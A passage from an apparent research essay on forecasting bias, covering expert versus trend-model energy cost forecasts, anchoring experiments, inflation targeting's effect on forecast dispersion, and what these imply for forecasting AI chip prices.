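The interview results give little support to the idea that fear of ridicule makes experts too cautious. If it were the main problem, experts should be more cautious in front of an interviewer than alone at a computer. But Nemet and colleagues found lower best-case costs in interviews, and the wind experts were too cautious even though they filled in their survey online. Still, a skilled interviewer might outweigh the embarrassment, and experts can worry about their reputation in a written survey too.

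The wind revision is consistent with both anchoring and sensible forecasting. Forecasters can reasonably start from the current cost, as the random walk with drift does, but they err when they expect too little change from it. As with the tournament's outdated table, only random assignment could isolate the effect of anchoring. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would have to vary whether the answers are anonymous.

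Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, still treat a general pessimism bias among experts as a hypothesis. Another possible cause they give is that people are bad at judging how small changes accumulate, which in a survey would also look much like anchoring.

### Where experts were too optimistic

Nuclear power is the main counterexample, because forecasters overestimated how fast it would improve. It was probably also the exception among the six technologies in the 2019 comparison. Trancik and colleagues report the same overestimate for power plants that burn biomass and capture the carbon. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was.

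Experts may make both kinds of error because they expect moderate progress from almost every technology. That would make them too pessimistic about technologies that improve quickly and too optimistic about those that barely improve. The 2030 forecasts by Meng and colleagues fit this explanation. The models gave lower costs than the experts did for modular technologies, which consist of many small, similar units, and higher costs for less modular ones. The explanation remains a conjecture until the 2030 costs are known. It also doesn't account for the forecasts of experts on gas turbines, a mature technology, who expected efficiency to improve more slowly than it had in the past.

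Researchers can use experts' knowledge without asking them to estimate costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%, but judging whether that is a success requires knowing how wide the ranges were.

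### How far the comparison carries over to AI chips

Superforecasters made the same kind of error about chips in 2022. Their median forecast implies 5.4 times as much computation per dollar after a decade, while Epoch AI's 2022 trend for the best-value GPUs implies about 10 times as much. The faster trend has been more accurate so far. But the superforecasters were generalists, and nobody has compared a large survey of chip engineers' forecasts with trend models the way Meng and colleagues did for energy.

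Solar panels are a fairly uniform product, so experts and models can forecast the same thing, the price of a watt of capacity. AI chips change their specifications with every generation, and their measured rate of progress depends on which numerical precision and which kind of price are used. An expert elicitation on chips would need to specify both, or some of the disagreement between experts and models would come from different definitions.

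Profit margins are a bigger obstacle. Many manufacturers compete to sell solar panels, which keeps prices fairly close to production costs. A few companies sell AI chips, at high margins, and

price = production cost / (1 − margin)

where the margin is the seller's share of the price. If a chipmaker cut its margin from 80% to 60%, the price would halve without any technical progress. Neither Wright's law nor an engineer's view of the technology can predict when that will happen, though someone who understands the competition might.

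Trend models also lose some of their advantage when data are scarce, as they still are for AI chips. Specialists may know about the next generation of chips before it appears in any price data. That knowledge should help most over a year or two, whereas the energy comparison covered forecasts up to ten years ahead.

An outdated starting price causes a larger forecasting error for chips than for turbines. If chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, a forecaster who uses last year's price for a given level of performance starts 49% too high, before making any judgement about the future.

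The energy results are evidence about purchase prices and production costs, but only weak evidence about GPU-hour prices. Levelised cost resembles the amortised cost of owning a chip, but it leaves out the extra profit that owners earn during a shortage, which pushed up rents in 2026. Shortages also affect energy technology. Solar prices rose in early 2021 when polysilicon, the main raw material, became expensive, and Gambhir warned Quartz that prices could hit a floor. A model that extends a smooth trend would miss such a reversal, and its forecast range would include the outcome only if past prices had been volatile enough.

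## Does seeing a number first change an expert's estimate?

Only experiments that randomly assign the number people see can distinguish anchoring from sensible use of the available data. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s and found that a number can shift estimates a long way even when it is irrelevant to the quantity being estimated, and that it affects professionals too.

### From wheels of fortune to list prices

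Tversky and Kahneman describe the best-known experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

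People can also anchor on a number they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Students who saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw them in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then underestimated how much the rest would increase the product. Someone who projects chip prices in their head could make the same mistake, because growth of 49% a year multiplies a quantity by 3.3 after three years but by 54 after ten.

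Estate agents are closer to chip forecasters because they estimate prices for a living. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested dozens of them in 1987, according to Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. The agents spent 20 minutes at a house for sale in Tucson, Arizona, with a ten-page packet of the information they normally use, including recent sales nearby. The packets differed only in the list price, which ranged from 11–12% below the official appraisal to 11–12% above it. The table shows the agents' average estimates, to the nearest $100, for a house officially appraised at $135,000.

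| List price shown | Appraised value | Recommended selling price | Reasonable purchase price | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,200 | $117,700 | $111,500 | $111,100 |
| $129,900 | $126,800 | $127,800 | $123,200 | $122,300 |
| $139,900 | $125,000 | $128,500 | $124,700 | $121,900 |
| $149,900 | $128,800 | $131,000 | $127,300 | $123,800 |

Most of the difference came from the lowest list price. Raising the list price from $119,900 to $129,900 added about $12,600 to the average appraisal, while raising it another $20,000 added only about $2,000. The agents may have recognised the higher prices as inflated, but each average includes few agents, so the pattern could also be noise. When the researchers asked the agents for their top three considerations, only one in ten mentioned the list price.

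### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index makes these results comparable:

anchoring index = (estimate of high-anchor group − estimate of low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates move as far as the anchors do. For the wheel of fortune, it is 20/55, or 0.36. For the estate agents' appraisals at the highest and lowest list prices, it is 14,600/30,000, or 0.49. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 0.67 for estate agents.

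An invented example shows how the index would work for hardware. Researchers ask two groups of chip specialists how many times more computing a dollar will buy in five years. One group first considers whether the gain will be more or less than 2 times, and the other whether it will be more or less than 20 times. The median answers are 5 times and 8 times. On a log scale, the index is the same whether the question is about performance per dollar or the price of a fixed amount of performance:

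anchoring index = ln(8/5) / ln(20/2) = 0.47 / 2.30 = 0.20

Anchors that differ by a factor of 10 produce answers that differ by a factor of 1.6. If the specialists' index were as high as the estate agents', which is 0.54 on a log scale, their answers would differ by a factor of 3.5. That would be a serious problem for a five-year forecast, though it is still smaller than the factor of about 7 between the ends of the 90% range in the earlier random-walk example (2.7 to 20 times).

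The index doesn't show which anchor had more influence. To find out, the researchers would need a third group that sees no number. If that group's median were 7 times, the low anchor would have reduced the estimate by a factor of 1.4, and the high anchor would have raised it by a factor of only 1.14.

### What replicates

Anchoring is one of the most reliable effects in psychology when people consider the number as a possible answer. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions in 36 samples, some in laboratories and some online, with 6,344 participants in total. The questions were about the height of Mount Everest, the population of Chicago, the distance from San Francisco to New York and the number of babies born each day in the United States. All four effects were statistically significant in every sample.

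The effects were also larger than in the original study, which Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman published in 1995. Klein and colleagues measured them with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Their values ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, compared with 0.93 in the original study. The comparison is rough because the original figure is an average over 15 questions from a study with a different design.

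The replication also used a different procedure. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people whether the quantity was greater or less than the anchor. In the replication, participants instead received a statement containing the anchor, for example that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet or that it is lower than 45,500 feet. Their average guesses were about 11,800 and 34,500 feet, an anchoring index of 0.52. Both statements are true, but a participant could reasonably suppose that nobody would mention 2,000 feet if the mountain were more than ten times as high. Some of the larger effect may therefore come from participants making reasonable inferences from a misleading hint.

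The evidence is weaker for numbers that are merely present in the surroundings. In a 2008 study by Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich, 207 people estimated what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States. The average was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a second large replication project, repeated this with 6,826 people and found averages of 49.9% and 49.0%, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The original researchers had worried that keyboard number keys might interfere, so 11 sites used pencil and paper. Those sites found no effect either.

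The number in a chip name like B200 or GB300 probably has no effect on anyone's price estimate. A published target is much more like the list price of a house. It concerns the quantity that forecasters are estimating, and they look at it because they think it might be relevant.

### Why the first number matters

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018) describe three partly overlapping explanations, each with some supporting evidence, in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*.

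Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. If they stop at the first value that seems plausible, a high anchor leaves them near the top of their plausible range and a low one near the bottom. Experts should then be harder to move, because they consider fewer values plausible. Absurd anchors should work about as well as merely high ones, because people end up at the same edge of the range. According to Plous, George Quattrone and colleagues found in 1984 that absurd numbers had as much effect as believable ones. They asked people, for example, whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. The explanation also suggests that people who try harder should adjust further, but paying them for accuracy did not help.

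Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in the 1990s that the anchor changes which facts come to mind. To decide whether a number is too high, people look for reasons it could be right, and those reasons are still fresh when they make their own estimate. A chip specialist may think of Tensor Cores and the jump to Blackwell chips after considering a 20-fold gain, but of slow memory and the shortage of 2026 after considering a 2-fold gain. On this account, extra effort doesn't help much, because even careful reasoning starts from a one-sided set of facts, but looking for reasons why the anchor is wrong should help. A number that nobody considers as an answer should have no effect, which fits the failed replication with the phone names.

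The remaining explanation is that people treat the number as information from someone who may know something. Shepperd and colleagues give the example of a competent project leader who thinks a programming task will take about ten hours. A developer who starts from that figure saves time and may well make a better estimate. If this were the only explanation, a number's influence would depend on its source, and a random number would have no influence.

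How much influence an informed number should have can be calculated. In the five-year random-walk example, the forecast had a standard deviation of 0.55 on the log scale. Suppose a chipmaker's targets miss by twice as much, 1.1, and are too high as often as too low. If the forecaster's errors and the chipmaker's are independent, the most accurate combination of the two gives the target a weight of

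weight = 0.55² / (0.55² + 1.1²) = 0.20

This weight is an anchoring index on a log scale. The specialists in the invented example had an index of 0.20, which would be correct if the gains of 2 and 20 times were targets from chipmakers like this one. If the researchers had picked the two numbers at random and said so, the correct index would be zero, and the same answers would show a bias.

Inference can't fully explain the effect, because a number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations. Shepperd and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a customer guessed that a software project would take two months, but admitted to having no experience with software and asked for a better estimate. The guess still strongly affected the developers. List prices are harder to interpret because a seller knows things about a house that a visitor can't see in 20 minutes.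 The agents were therefore right to give the list price some weight, and the experiment can't show whether they gave it too much. The same problem applies to published chip targets and to the outdated price table in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

### Does an anchor narrow the range?

Most anchoring experiments collect a single estimate from each person, so they show whether the estimate moved but not whether the person became more certain. Evidence on the ranges people give comes mainly from related studies of whether people anchor on their own best guess.

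People's ranges are usually too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman summarise studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. In most of these studies, about 30% of the true values fell outside the ranges. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 2.2 times as wide. An equally overconfident chip forecaster whose range should have been 2.7 to 20 times would give a range of about 4.7 to 11.5 times.

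Tversky and Kahneman think people give ranges that are too narrow because they start from their best guess and adjust too little in each direction. To test this, they used 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, one group gave either a value they thought had a 10% chance of being too high or one they thought had a 10% chance of being too low. A second group saw the first group's median answers and estimated the odds that each was above the true value. Without any bias, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1.

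The two groups erred in opposite directions. Events that the first group considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time. Events that the second group considered 34% likely on average happened 26% of the time, so that group was somewhat too cautious. Seeing a specific number made people less certain than having to come up with one themselves. So showing people a number doesn't always narrow their range, and the form of the question also matters. A chip forecaster who gives a 20-fold gain as the top of a 90% range might put the chance of a larger gain well above 5% if asked directly.

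A target could still narrow forecasters' ranges by bringing to mind only the facts that fit it. Some narrowing would be justified if the target is informative. In the example with a weight of 0.20, combining the two sources lowers the standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.49, making the range about 11% narrower on the log scale. Forecasters who halved their ranges after seeing such a target would be treating it as much stronger evidence than it is.

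### Warnings and training

Simple warnings do little to reduce the effect. Shepperd and colleagues cite experiments in which software professionals were influenced by numbers they had been explicitly told to ignore. In another experiment, developers knew that a customer could not estimate time competently, but the customer's expectation still strongly affected their predictions. Afterwards they denied any influence or said it was slight, much as the estate agents rarely mentioned the list price. Forecasters who say they ignored a company's target may sincerely believe it, but their statements are weak evidence that they did.

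According to Shepperd and colleagues, teaching people about biases reduced anchoring a little in some studies and had no effect in others. Matthew Welsh and colleagues found in one study that teaching reduced overconfidence but not anchoring. This fits poorly with the idea that anchoring makes ranges too narrow, since one would then expect the two to improve together.

Shepperd and colleagues ran their own test with 410 professional software developers from 15 companies in seven countries. They randomly asked each developer either whether their productivity on their last project was greater than 1 line of code an hour or whether it was less than 200. The developers then estimated their actual productivity. Although they were estimating their own past work, the two groups' averages, excluding the most extreme answers, differed by about 60 lines an hour.

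Before answering, 118 of the developers had attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on estimation biases, including anchoring. The anchors affected them less, with a Cohen's d of 0.72 compared with 1.19. Almost all of the reduction was in the effect of the high anchor.

| | Median after low anchor (lines per hour) | Median after high anchor (lines per hour) | Anchoring index, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
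| No workshop | 10 | 100 | 0.43 |
| Workshop | 10 | 30 | 0.21 |

The workshop also cut the variance of the estimates to about a third. Developers who saw the high number differed less in their estimates, so in this case less anchoring came with more agreement.

These figures probably overstate how much training helps. The researchers randomly assigned the anchors but not the workshop. They compared attendees with developers from earlier experiments, and estimates varied a lot between countries. To reduce this problem, they excluded Nepal, Vietnam and the United Kingdom from the comparison, which left 272 developers. But none of the remaining Romanians had attended the workshop, and all the New Zealanders had. Attendees also made their estimates right after the workshop, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts. Their answers depended less on the anchor, but weren't necessarily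 more accurate, because nobody knew their true productivity.

Forecasters can also reduce anchoring, though not eliminate it, by looking for reasons the anchor might be wrong or by introducing a second, more relevant number. Plous suggests imagining an anchor equally extreme in the opposite direction. A forecaster who has read about a 20-fold target would then seriously consider what a gain of only 2-fold would look like.

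### Surveys about AI

The wording of a question also strongly affects forecasts about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the probability that this would happen within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The probability reached 50% after 34 years in the first group's forecasts and after 17 years in the second group's.

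Anchoring could explain this, since the respondents who saw fixed years had just read numbers as high as 50. But the two groups also had different tasks, as in Tversky and Kahneman's test with odds, and the survey can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of anchoring. Earlier surveys in the series had found the same pattern. Grace and colleagues didn't know which version was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

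Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the same chance of full automation of all occupations only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not attribute the whole 69-year gap to framing. Only respondents to the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions on specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the technology rather than when it would be possible.

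The most extreme result comes from surveys by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament team. They asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, they first showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president. Respondents then answered in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

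The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so how much each contributed is unknown. People may associate percentages with everyday uncertainty and "1 in X" with lotteries. The respondents were members of the public, and specialists who have already settled on an answer are probably harder to influence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament debated for four months without either side materially changing the other's views. The researchers did not test whether the examples would have changed those participants' forecasts.

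These surveys asked about dates and risks, not prices. Grace and colleagues did ask about the falling cost of computing, but only how much it had contributed to AI progress. Effects this large are unlikely for chip prices because forecasters can look up what a chip costs today and how fast its price-performance has been improving, whereas they have no comparable starting point for the probability of human extinction.

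## Do official targets narrow forecasts or bias them?

Researchers have apparently not published any experiment that showed a target to some forecasters of computing prices, chosen at random, but not to others, so there is no direct evidence on whether a target narrows or biases these forecasts. Inflation forecasts are the best-studied substitute, because central banks have announced numerical targets since 1990 and researchers have tracked what professional forecasters expected. Cost targets for fuel cells and solar power are more like chip targets, but there is less evidence on them.

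A few experiments on other subjects resemble the missing test. The closest in design is *Uncertainty, Anchoring, and Expectations Formation* (Radoc and Daway-Ducanes, 2024), which used an online price-forecasting game to study how a non-binding target band affects forecast quality. In games of this type, players' forecasts help set the price, so the price can fall within the band because players expect it to. Outside forecasters' expectations have much less effect on the price of a chip.

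Two other experiments suggest that seeing a number can shift people's forecasts toward it, with quite different effects on accuracy. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports an online experiment with 13,000 predictions in which some participants first saw factual hints. The hints were usually in the same unit as the answer, such as dollars or degrees, but many were of little use in predicting it. Predictions still shifted toward the hints, and they shifted as much for people with a good record as for everyone else.

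*Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (2014) describes a market in which forecasters edited a shared probability. Half of them, chosen at random, had to state their own estimate before editing. Their edits were closer to the market's existing value than their own estimates had been. The influence of earlier edits did not reduce accuracy and may have increased it, probably because the existing value already reflected what other forecasters knew. Only 80 people in this group made edits, so the result is tentative.

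### Long-run inflation forecasts

Under inflation targeting, a central bank announces a number, such as 2% a year, and adjusts interest rates to reach it. Levin, Natalucci and Piger (2004), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Inflation Targeting*, compared five countries with targets (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom) with the United States, Japan and an average of four euro countries. They used surveys of market forecasters from 1994 to 2003 and estimated

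change in forecast = constant + β × change in average inflation over the past three years

If forecasters trust a target, recent inflation should hardly affect their long-run forecasts, and β should be close to zero.

| Years ahead | β in countries with a target | β in countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 6–10 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

When three-year average inflation rose by one percentage point, forecasters in countries without a target raised their forecasts for six to ten years ahead by about a quarter of a point, while forecasters in targeting countries barely changed theirs. The standard errors in the last row are 0.05 and 0.08, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

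Overall, though, long-run forecasts changed more from one survey to the next in the targeting countries. The changes had an average standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points there, compared with 0.11 in the United States and 0.10 in the euro countries. Levin and colleagues think forecasters were reacting to other things, such as the chance that Sweden or the United Kingdom would join the euro.

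The countries also chose whether to adopt a target, so something else about them could explain the difference. In a similar study that Levin and colleagues cite, long-run forecasts for the euro area from 1999 to 2002 responded about as little to short-run forecasts as those in the five targeting countries did. If that result holds, a central bank can steady expectations without a formal target.

### The same target before and after independence

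Britain's experience comes closer to testing the effect of the target itself, because the government announced one more than four years before it let the central bank set interest rates. In *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010) measured how much compensation bond investors demanded for inflation nine to ten years ahead, which covers both the inflation they expected and the risk of being wrong.

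The compensation investors demanded for inflation did not noticeably fall when the British government announced a 2.5% target in October 1992. It fell by 0.75 percentage points in one day on 6 May 1997, when the government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The target was 2.5% on both dates, so investors seem to have cared much more about who had the power to pursue it than about the number.

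Their response to economic news changed too. From 1993 to 1997, a core retail price figure one standard deviation above expectations raised the compensation by 2.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). From 1998 to 2005, the response was −0.8 basis points and not statistically significant. The United States had no numerical target in those years, and a similar surprise in core consumer prices raised the compensation there by 1.5 basis points. These effects are small, but they accumulate because statistics come out every month. Sweden, which had a target, showed no significant response to news.

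Once investors trusted the British inflation target, they followed it when it moved. In December 2003 the government switched to a different price index, which in effect raised the target by a little less than half a percentage point. The compensation investors demanded for inflation rose by about 0.4 points. That gives an anchoring index of nearly 1, but in this case it was sensible for investors to follow the target.

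### Do forecasters agree more?

British forecasters agreed closely after the Bank of England became independent. In late 2001, about two-thirds of them expected inflation nine quarters later to be within 0.1 percentage points of the target, and nearly all expected it to be within 0.4. In the American survey, which asked about average inflation over ten years, only a third gave answers close to the most common one, 2.5%. The rest were spread almost evenly between 1.5% and 3.2%. Agreement should have been easier for the Americans, because years of high and low inflation partly cancel out in a ten-year average.

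British forecasters may agree partly because those with no view of their own write down the target. The comparison also covers only disagreement between forecasters, but Gürkaynak and colleagues point out that a credible target should also make each forecaster less uncertain.

Studies of more countries find a smaller and less consistent effect. Capistrán and Ramos-Francia (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Affect the Dispersion of Inflation Expectations?*, used 16 years of monthly forecasts for 25 countries, 14 of which had targets. They found that dispersion was lower under targeting, after adjusting for the level and variance of inflation and other factors. The full effect did not appear until the third year, and it was statistically significant only in developing countries.

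In *Inflation targeting and private sector forecasts*, Cecchetti and Hakkio (2009) found that targeting had little effect on the spread of forecasts. They studied 15 economies, nearly all of them rich, from 1989 to 2009. In six, the central bank started or stopped targeting inflation during that period. The standard deviation of forecasts for the current and next year fell significantly in Australia and the United Kingdom but rose significantly in Norway. Results were mixed in Canada, Spain and Switzerland. Across their models, any reduction was small and rarely estimated precisely.

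Ordinary information narrowed the forecasts much more reliably than official targets did. Inflation forecasts made in January for the following year had an average standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points. By December of the year being forecast, it had fallen to 0.09, because most of that year's inflation was already known.

*Disagreement about Future Inflation* (Brito, Carrière-Swallow and Gruss, 2018) offers an explanation for the mixed results. It measures the interquartile range of one-year-ahead forecasts, which is the spread of the middle half, in 44 economies from 1989 to 2016. After a country adopted an inflation target, the range was 18 basis points narrower on average. In developing economies it was about 33 basis points narrower, a large change given their median range of 56. In advanced economies it was only about 2 basis points narrower, which could easily be chance.

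Central banks usually became more open when they adopted a target, for example by explaining their decisions and publishing their own forecasts. When Brito and colleagues adjusted for an index of transparency, targeting had no additional effect on disagreement in either group of countries. Developing countries gained most because their central banks had been the most secretive. Openness seems to have mattered more than the target itself, although the two often changed together and are hard to separate. A company that announces a cost goal for its chips without saying how it will get there resembles a central bank that announces a target without explaining its decisions.

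### Believing a target too late

Forecasters can also err by giving a target too little weight. In *Targeting inflation expectations?*, Duggal (2026) studied 32 countries between 1991 and 2019 and estimated how far inflation forecasts moved around the time a target was adopted, beyond the normal adjustment to past errors. One-year-ahead forecasts did not clearly shift when central banks announced the target or when they implemented it, though actual inflation fell in the first three quarters after implementation.

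Forecast errors increased in many countries after they adopted inflation targets, because inflation was falling and forecasters were slow to lower their forecasts. Many would have been more accurate if they had trusted the target sooner, but they could not have known this at the time, and some central banks had given them good reason for doubt. Duggal concludes that central banks earn credibility by delivering low inflation. This is consistent with the earlier study of 25 countries, in which targets affected the dispersion of forecasts slowly.

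This is consistent with the results on long-run forecasts, because a central bank has little control over inflation in the next few months. Even a fully trusted target should therefore affect one-year forecasts less than ten-year ones. The United States showed the same contrast after August 2020, when its central bank began to allow inflation above 2% for a while. Duncan, Martínez García and Miller (2025), in *Tempting FAIT*, estimate that the change raised short-term inflation expectations by 0.8 percentage points, while long-term expectations stayed well anchored.

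### The pull of last month's figure

Without a trusted target, forecasters may lean on the latest figure instead. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, looked for this in average forecasts of monthly American statistics, such as retail sales and consumer confidence, from the 1990s to 2006. They assumed that

forecast = λ × unbiased prediction + (1 − λ) × recent value

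If last month's figure was 100 and the unbiased prediction is 110, a forecaster who gives last month's figure a weight of 30% will forecast 107. The error is predictable because the outcome will, on average, be further from last month's figure than the forecast is. Campbell and Sharpe found this pattern for most of the statistics. The excess weight on recent values was typically about 30%, but it was about 20% for retail sales and 40% for consumer confidence.

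Bond traders apparently corrected for the bias in the forecasts. Yields moved when a figure differed from the bias-adjusted forecast, but did not respond to the predictable part of the forecast error.

Others dispute that the bias exists. Hess and Orbe (2013), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, argue that the test for it gives biased results when analysts use more information than the test assumes. They also found that correcting the forecasts for the supposed bias did not improve them, which is hard to explain if the bias is real.

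Averaging could also produce the pattern without any bias. Suppose each analyst has a private but unreliable clue about this month's figure, and sensibly moves only halfway from last month's figure towards what the clue suggests. Averaging the forecasts cancels out the errors in the clues, but since each analyst moved only halfway, the average will be too close to last month's figure even though every analyst reasoned correctly.

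Growth of 49% a year gives a 7.4-fold gain over five years. If forecasters put the same 30% weight on no change for chips, on a log scale, they would predict a gain of only about 4 times. An ambitious target might partly offset this error. But the 30% figure may not apply to chips, because monthly statistics mostly fluctuate around a level, while price-performance has a strong trend that forecasters know about.

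### Cost targets for fuel cells and solar power

Government agencies that fund research often publish cost targets, and these can have little to do with what the agency expects. According to *U.S. DOE Progress Towards Developing Low-Cost, High Performance, Durable Polymer Electrolyte Membranes*, the US Department of Energy set a target of $30 per kilowatt for fuel cells in cars. It based the target on what fuel cells would have to cost to compete with petrol engines, with advice from carmakers and energy companies. The figure would be much the same whether fuel cells were improving quickly or not at all. The target does show that the department thought the goal worth funding, which is weak evidence that its engineers considered it possible.

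A later review, *Research Progress, Trends, and Current State of Development on PEMFC*, gives a target of $40 for 2020 and still treats about $30 as the ultimate goal. The $40 target assumes that manufacturers make about 500,000 systems a year, far more than they have ever sold. Anyone who read it as a forecast of what carmakers would pay in 2020 would have confused the price at that volume with the price at actual volumes, much as a forecaster might confuse the price of an AI chip with the price of a complete server.

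For solar power, by contrast, the department set a goal in 2011 of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for large plants by 2020, and it announced in 2017 that the industry had already reached it. Experts and trend models in those years mostly predicted slower declines in solar costs than occurred, so many forecasters would probably have done better to give this target more weight. These cases show that the same agency's targets can mislead in either direction, but one success and one delay can't show how reliable such targets are in general.

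Comparing experts' estimates with an official target does not show how much the target influenced them. Suppose the target for a technology is $40 and the experts' median estimate is $60. If their median would have been $80 without the target, the target moved it about 40% of the way to $40 on a log scale, even though they seem to have discounted it. If their median would have been $60 anyway, the target had no effect. Most specialists already know their field's official targets, so researchers would struggle to find a comparison group that had never seen them.

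### Agreement and accuracy

A target that brings forecasts closer together can make each forecaster more accurate while making their average less accurate. To see why, imagine 25 people who forecast the price of computing in five years. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.55 on a log scale, as in the earlier random-walk example. That is a factor of about 1.7 either way. An organisation then publishes a target, and everyone moves halfway towards it. If the target's own error has a standard deviation of τ and is independent of theirs, then

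variance of one forecaster's error = 0.5² × 0.55² + 0.5² × τ²

variance of the average's error = 0.5² × 0.55² / 25 + 0.5² × τ²

Averaging the forecasts shrinks the first term by a factor of 25 because the forecasters' own errors mostly cancel. It doesn't reduce the error they copied from the target, because they all copied the same share of it.

| Target | Dispersion of forecasts | Typical error of one forecaster | Typical error of the average |
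|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Accurate (τ = 0.10) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| As accurate as one forecaster (τ = 0.55) | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Half as accurate (τ = 1.10) | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Dispersion halves in every case, so it doesn't show which kind of target the forecasters have seen. With the accurate target, both the individual forecasts and their average improve. In the third row, each forecaster's typical error falls from 0.55 to 0.39, but the error of the average rises from 0.11 to 0.28. Moving halfway to the target is right for a forecaster who has only their own forecast and an equally accurate target. The harm comes from averaging the forecasts as if they were still independent.

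The example probably exaggerates the harm, because real forecasters' errors are rarely independent, as the wind surveys showed. When forecasters already share most of their error, averaging removes little of it, so a target can't reduce the benefit of averaging as much.

Economists have had a related debate about whether central banks can do harm by publishing information. Cecchetti and Hakkio describe a theory by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which people want to be accurate but also want to stay close to what others think. People therefore give public information more weight than they would if they cared only about accuracy, and any error in it spreads through the economy. Lars Svensson replied that more public information does harm in this model only if it is at least eight times as noisy as what people know privately. He considered this unlikely because central banks' forecasts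 are at least as good as those of private economists.

Svensson's reply is less reassuring for forecasts of chip prices, because a company or an agency may not publish numbers as reliable as a central bank's. The model also measures the value of public information by the average error of individuals, whereas readers of a combined forecast care about the error of the average forecast. In the table, the error of the average forecast increases even when the target is as accurate as a typical forecaster.

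A target's likely accuracy depends largely on how much control its publisher has over the outcome. A central bank can change interest rates when inflation drifts from its target, and can keep doing so for years. A research agency can pay for work on cheaper fuel cells but can't make it succeed or make people buy the cars. A commentator who says that computing should cost a tenth as much by 2030 can't make that happen. So when forecasters cluster around a target, their agreement probably reflects knowledge if the target is the central bank's, but is mostly a shared error if it is the commentator's.

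Chip companies have less control over whether they meet their targets than a central bank does, but more than a research agency, and their control depends on which price is being forecast. A chipmaker sets the purchase price of its own chips, so it can meet a price-performance target by accepting a lower margin even if its engineers fall short. It has much less control over the GPU-hour price. Agreement among forecasts around a chipmaker's target is therefore better evidence about the purchase price of its next chip than about what that chip will cost to rent.

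## Do the chip industry's own targets make themselves come true?

The chip industry has had Moore's law for longer than any central bank has had an inflation target. In its usual form, the law is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern AI chip has billions of them. The law began as one engineer's forecast and became a schedule for the whole industry. Many of the people who have studied it think the schedule helped produce the progress it described. If they are right, forecasters should give the industry's targets more weight than they would give a mere prediction, at least when forecasting the quantity that the targets describe.

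### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

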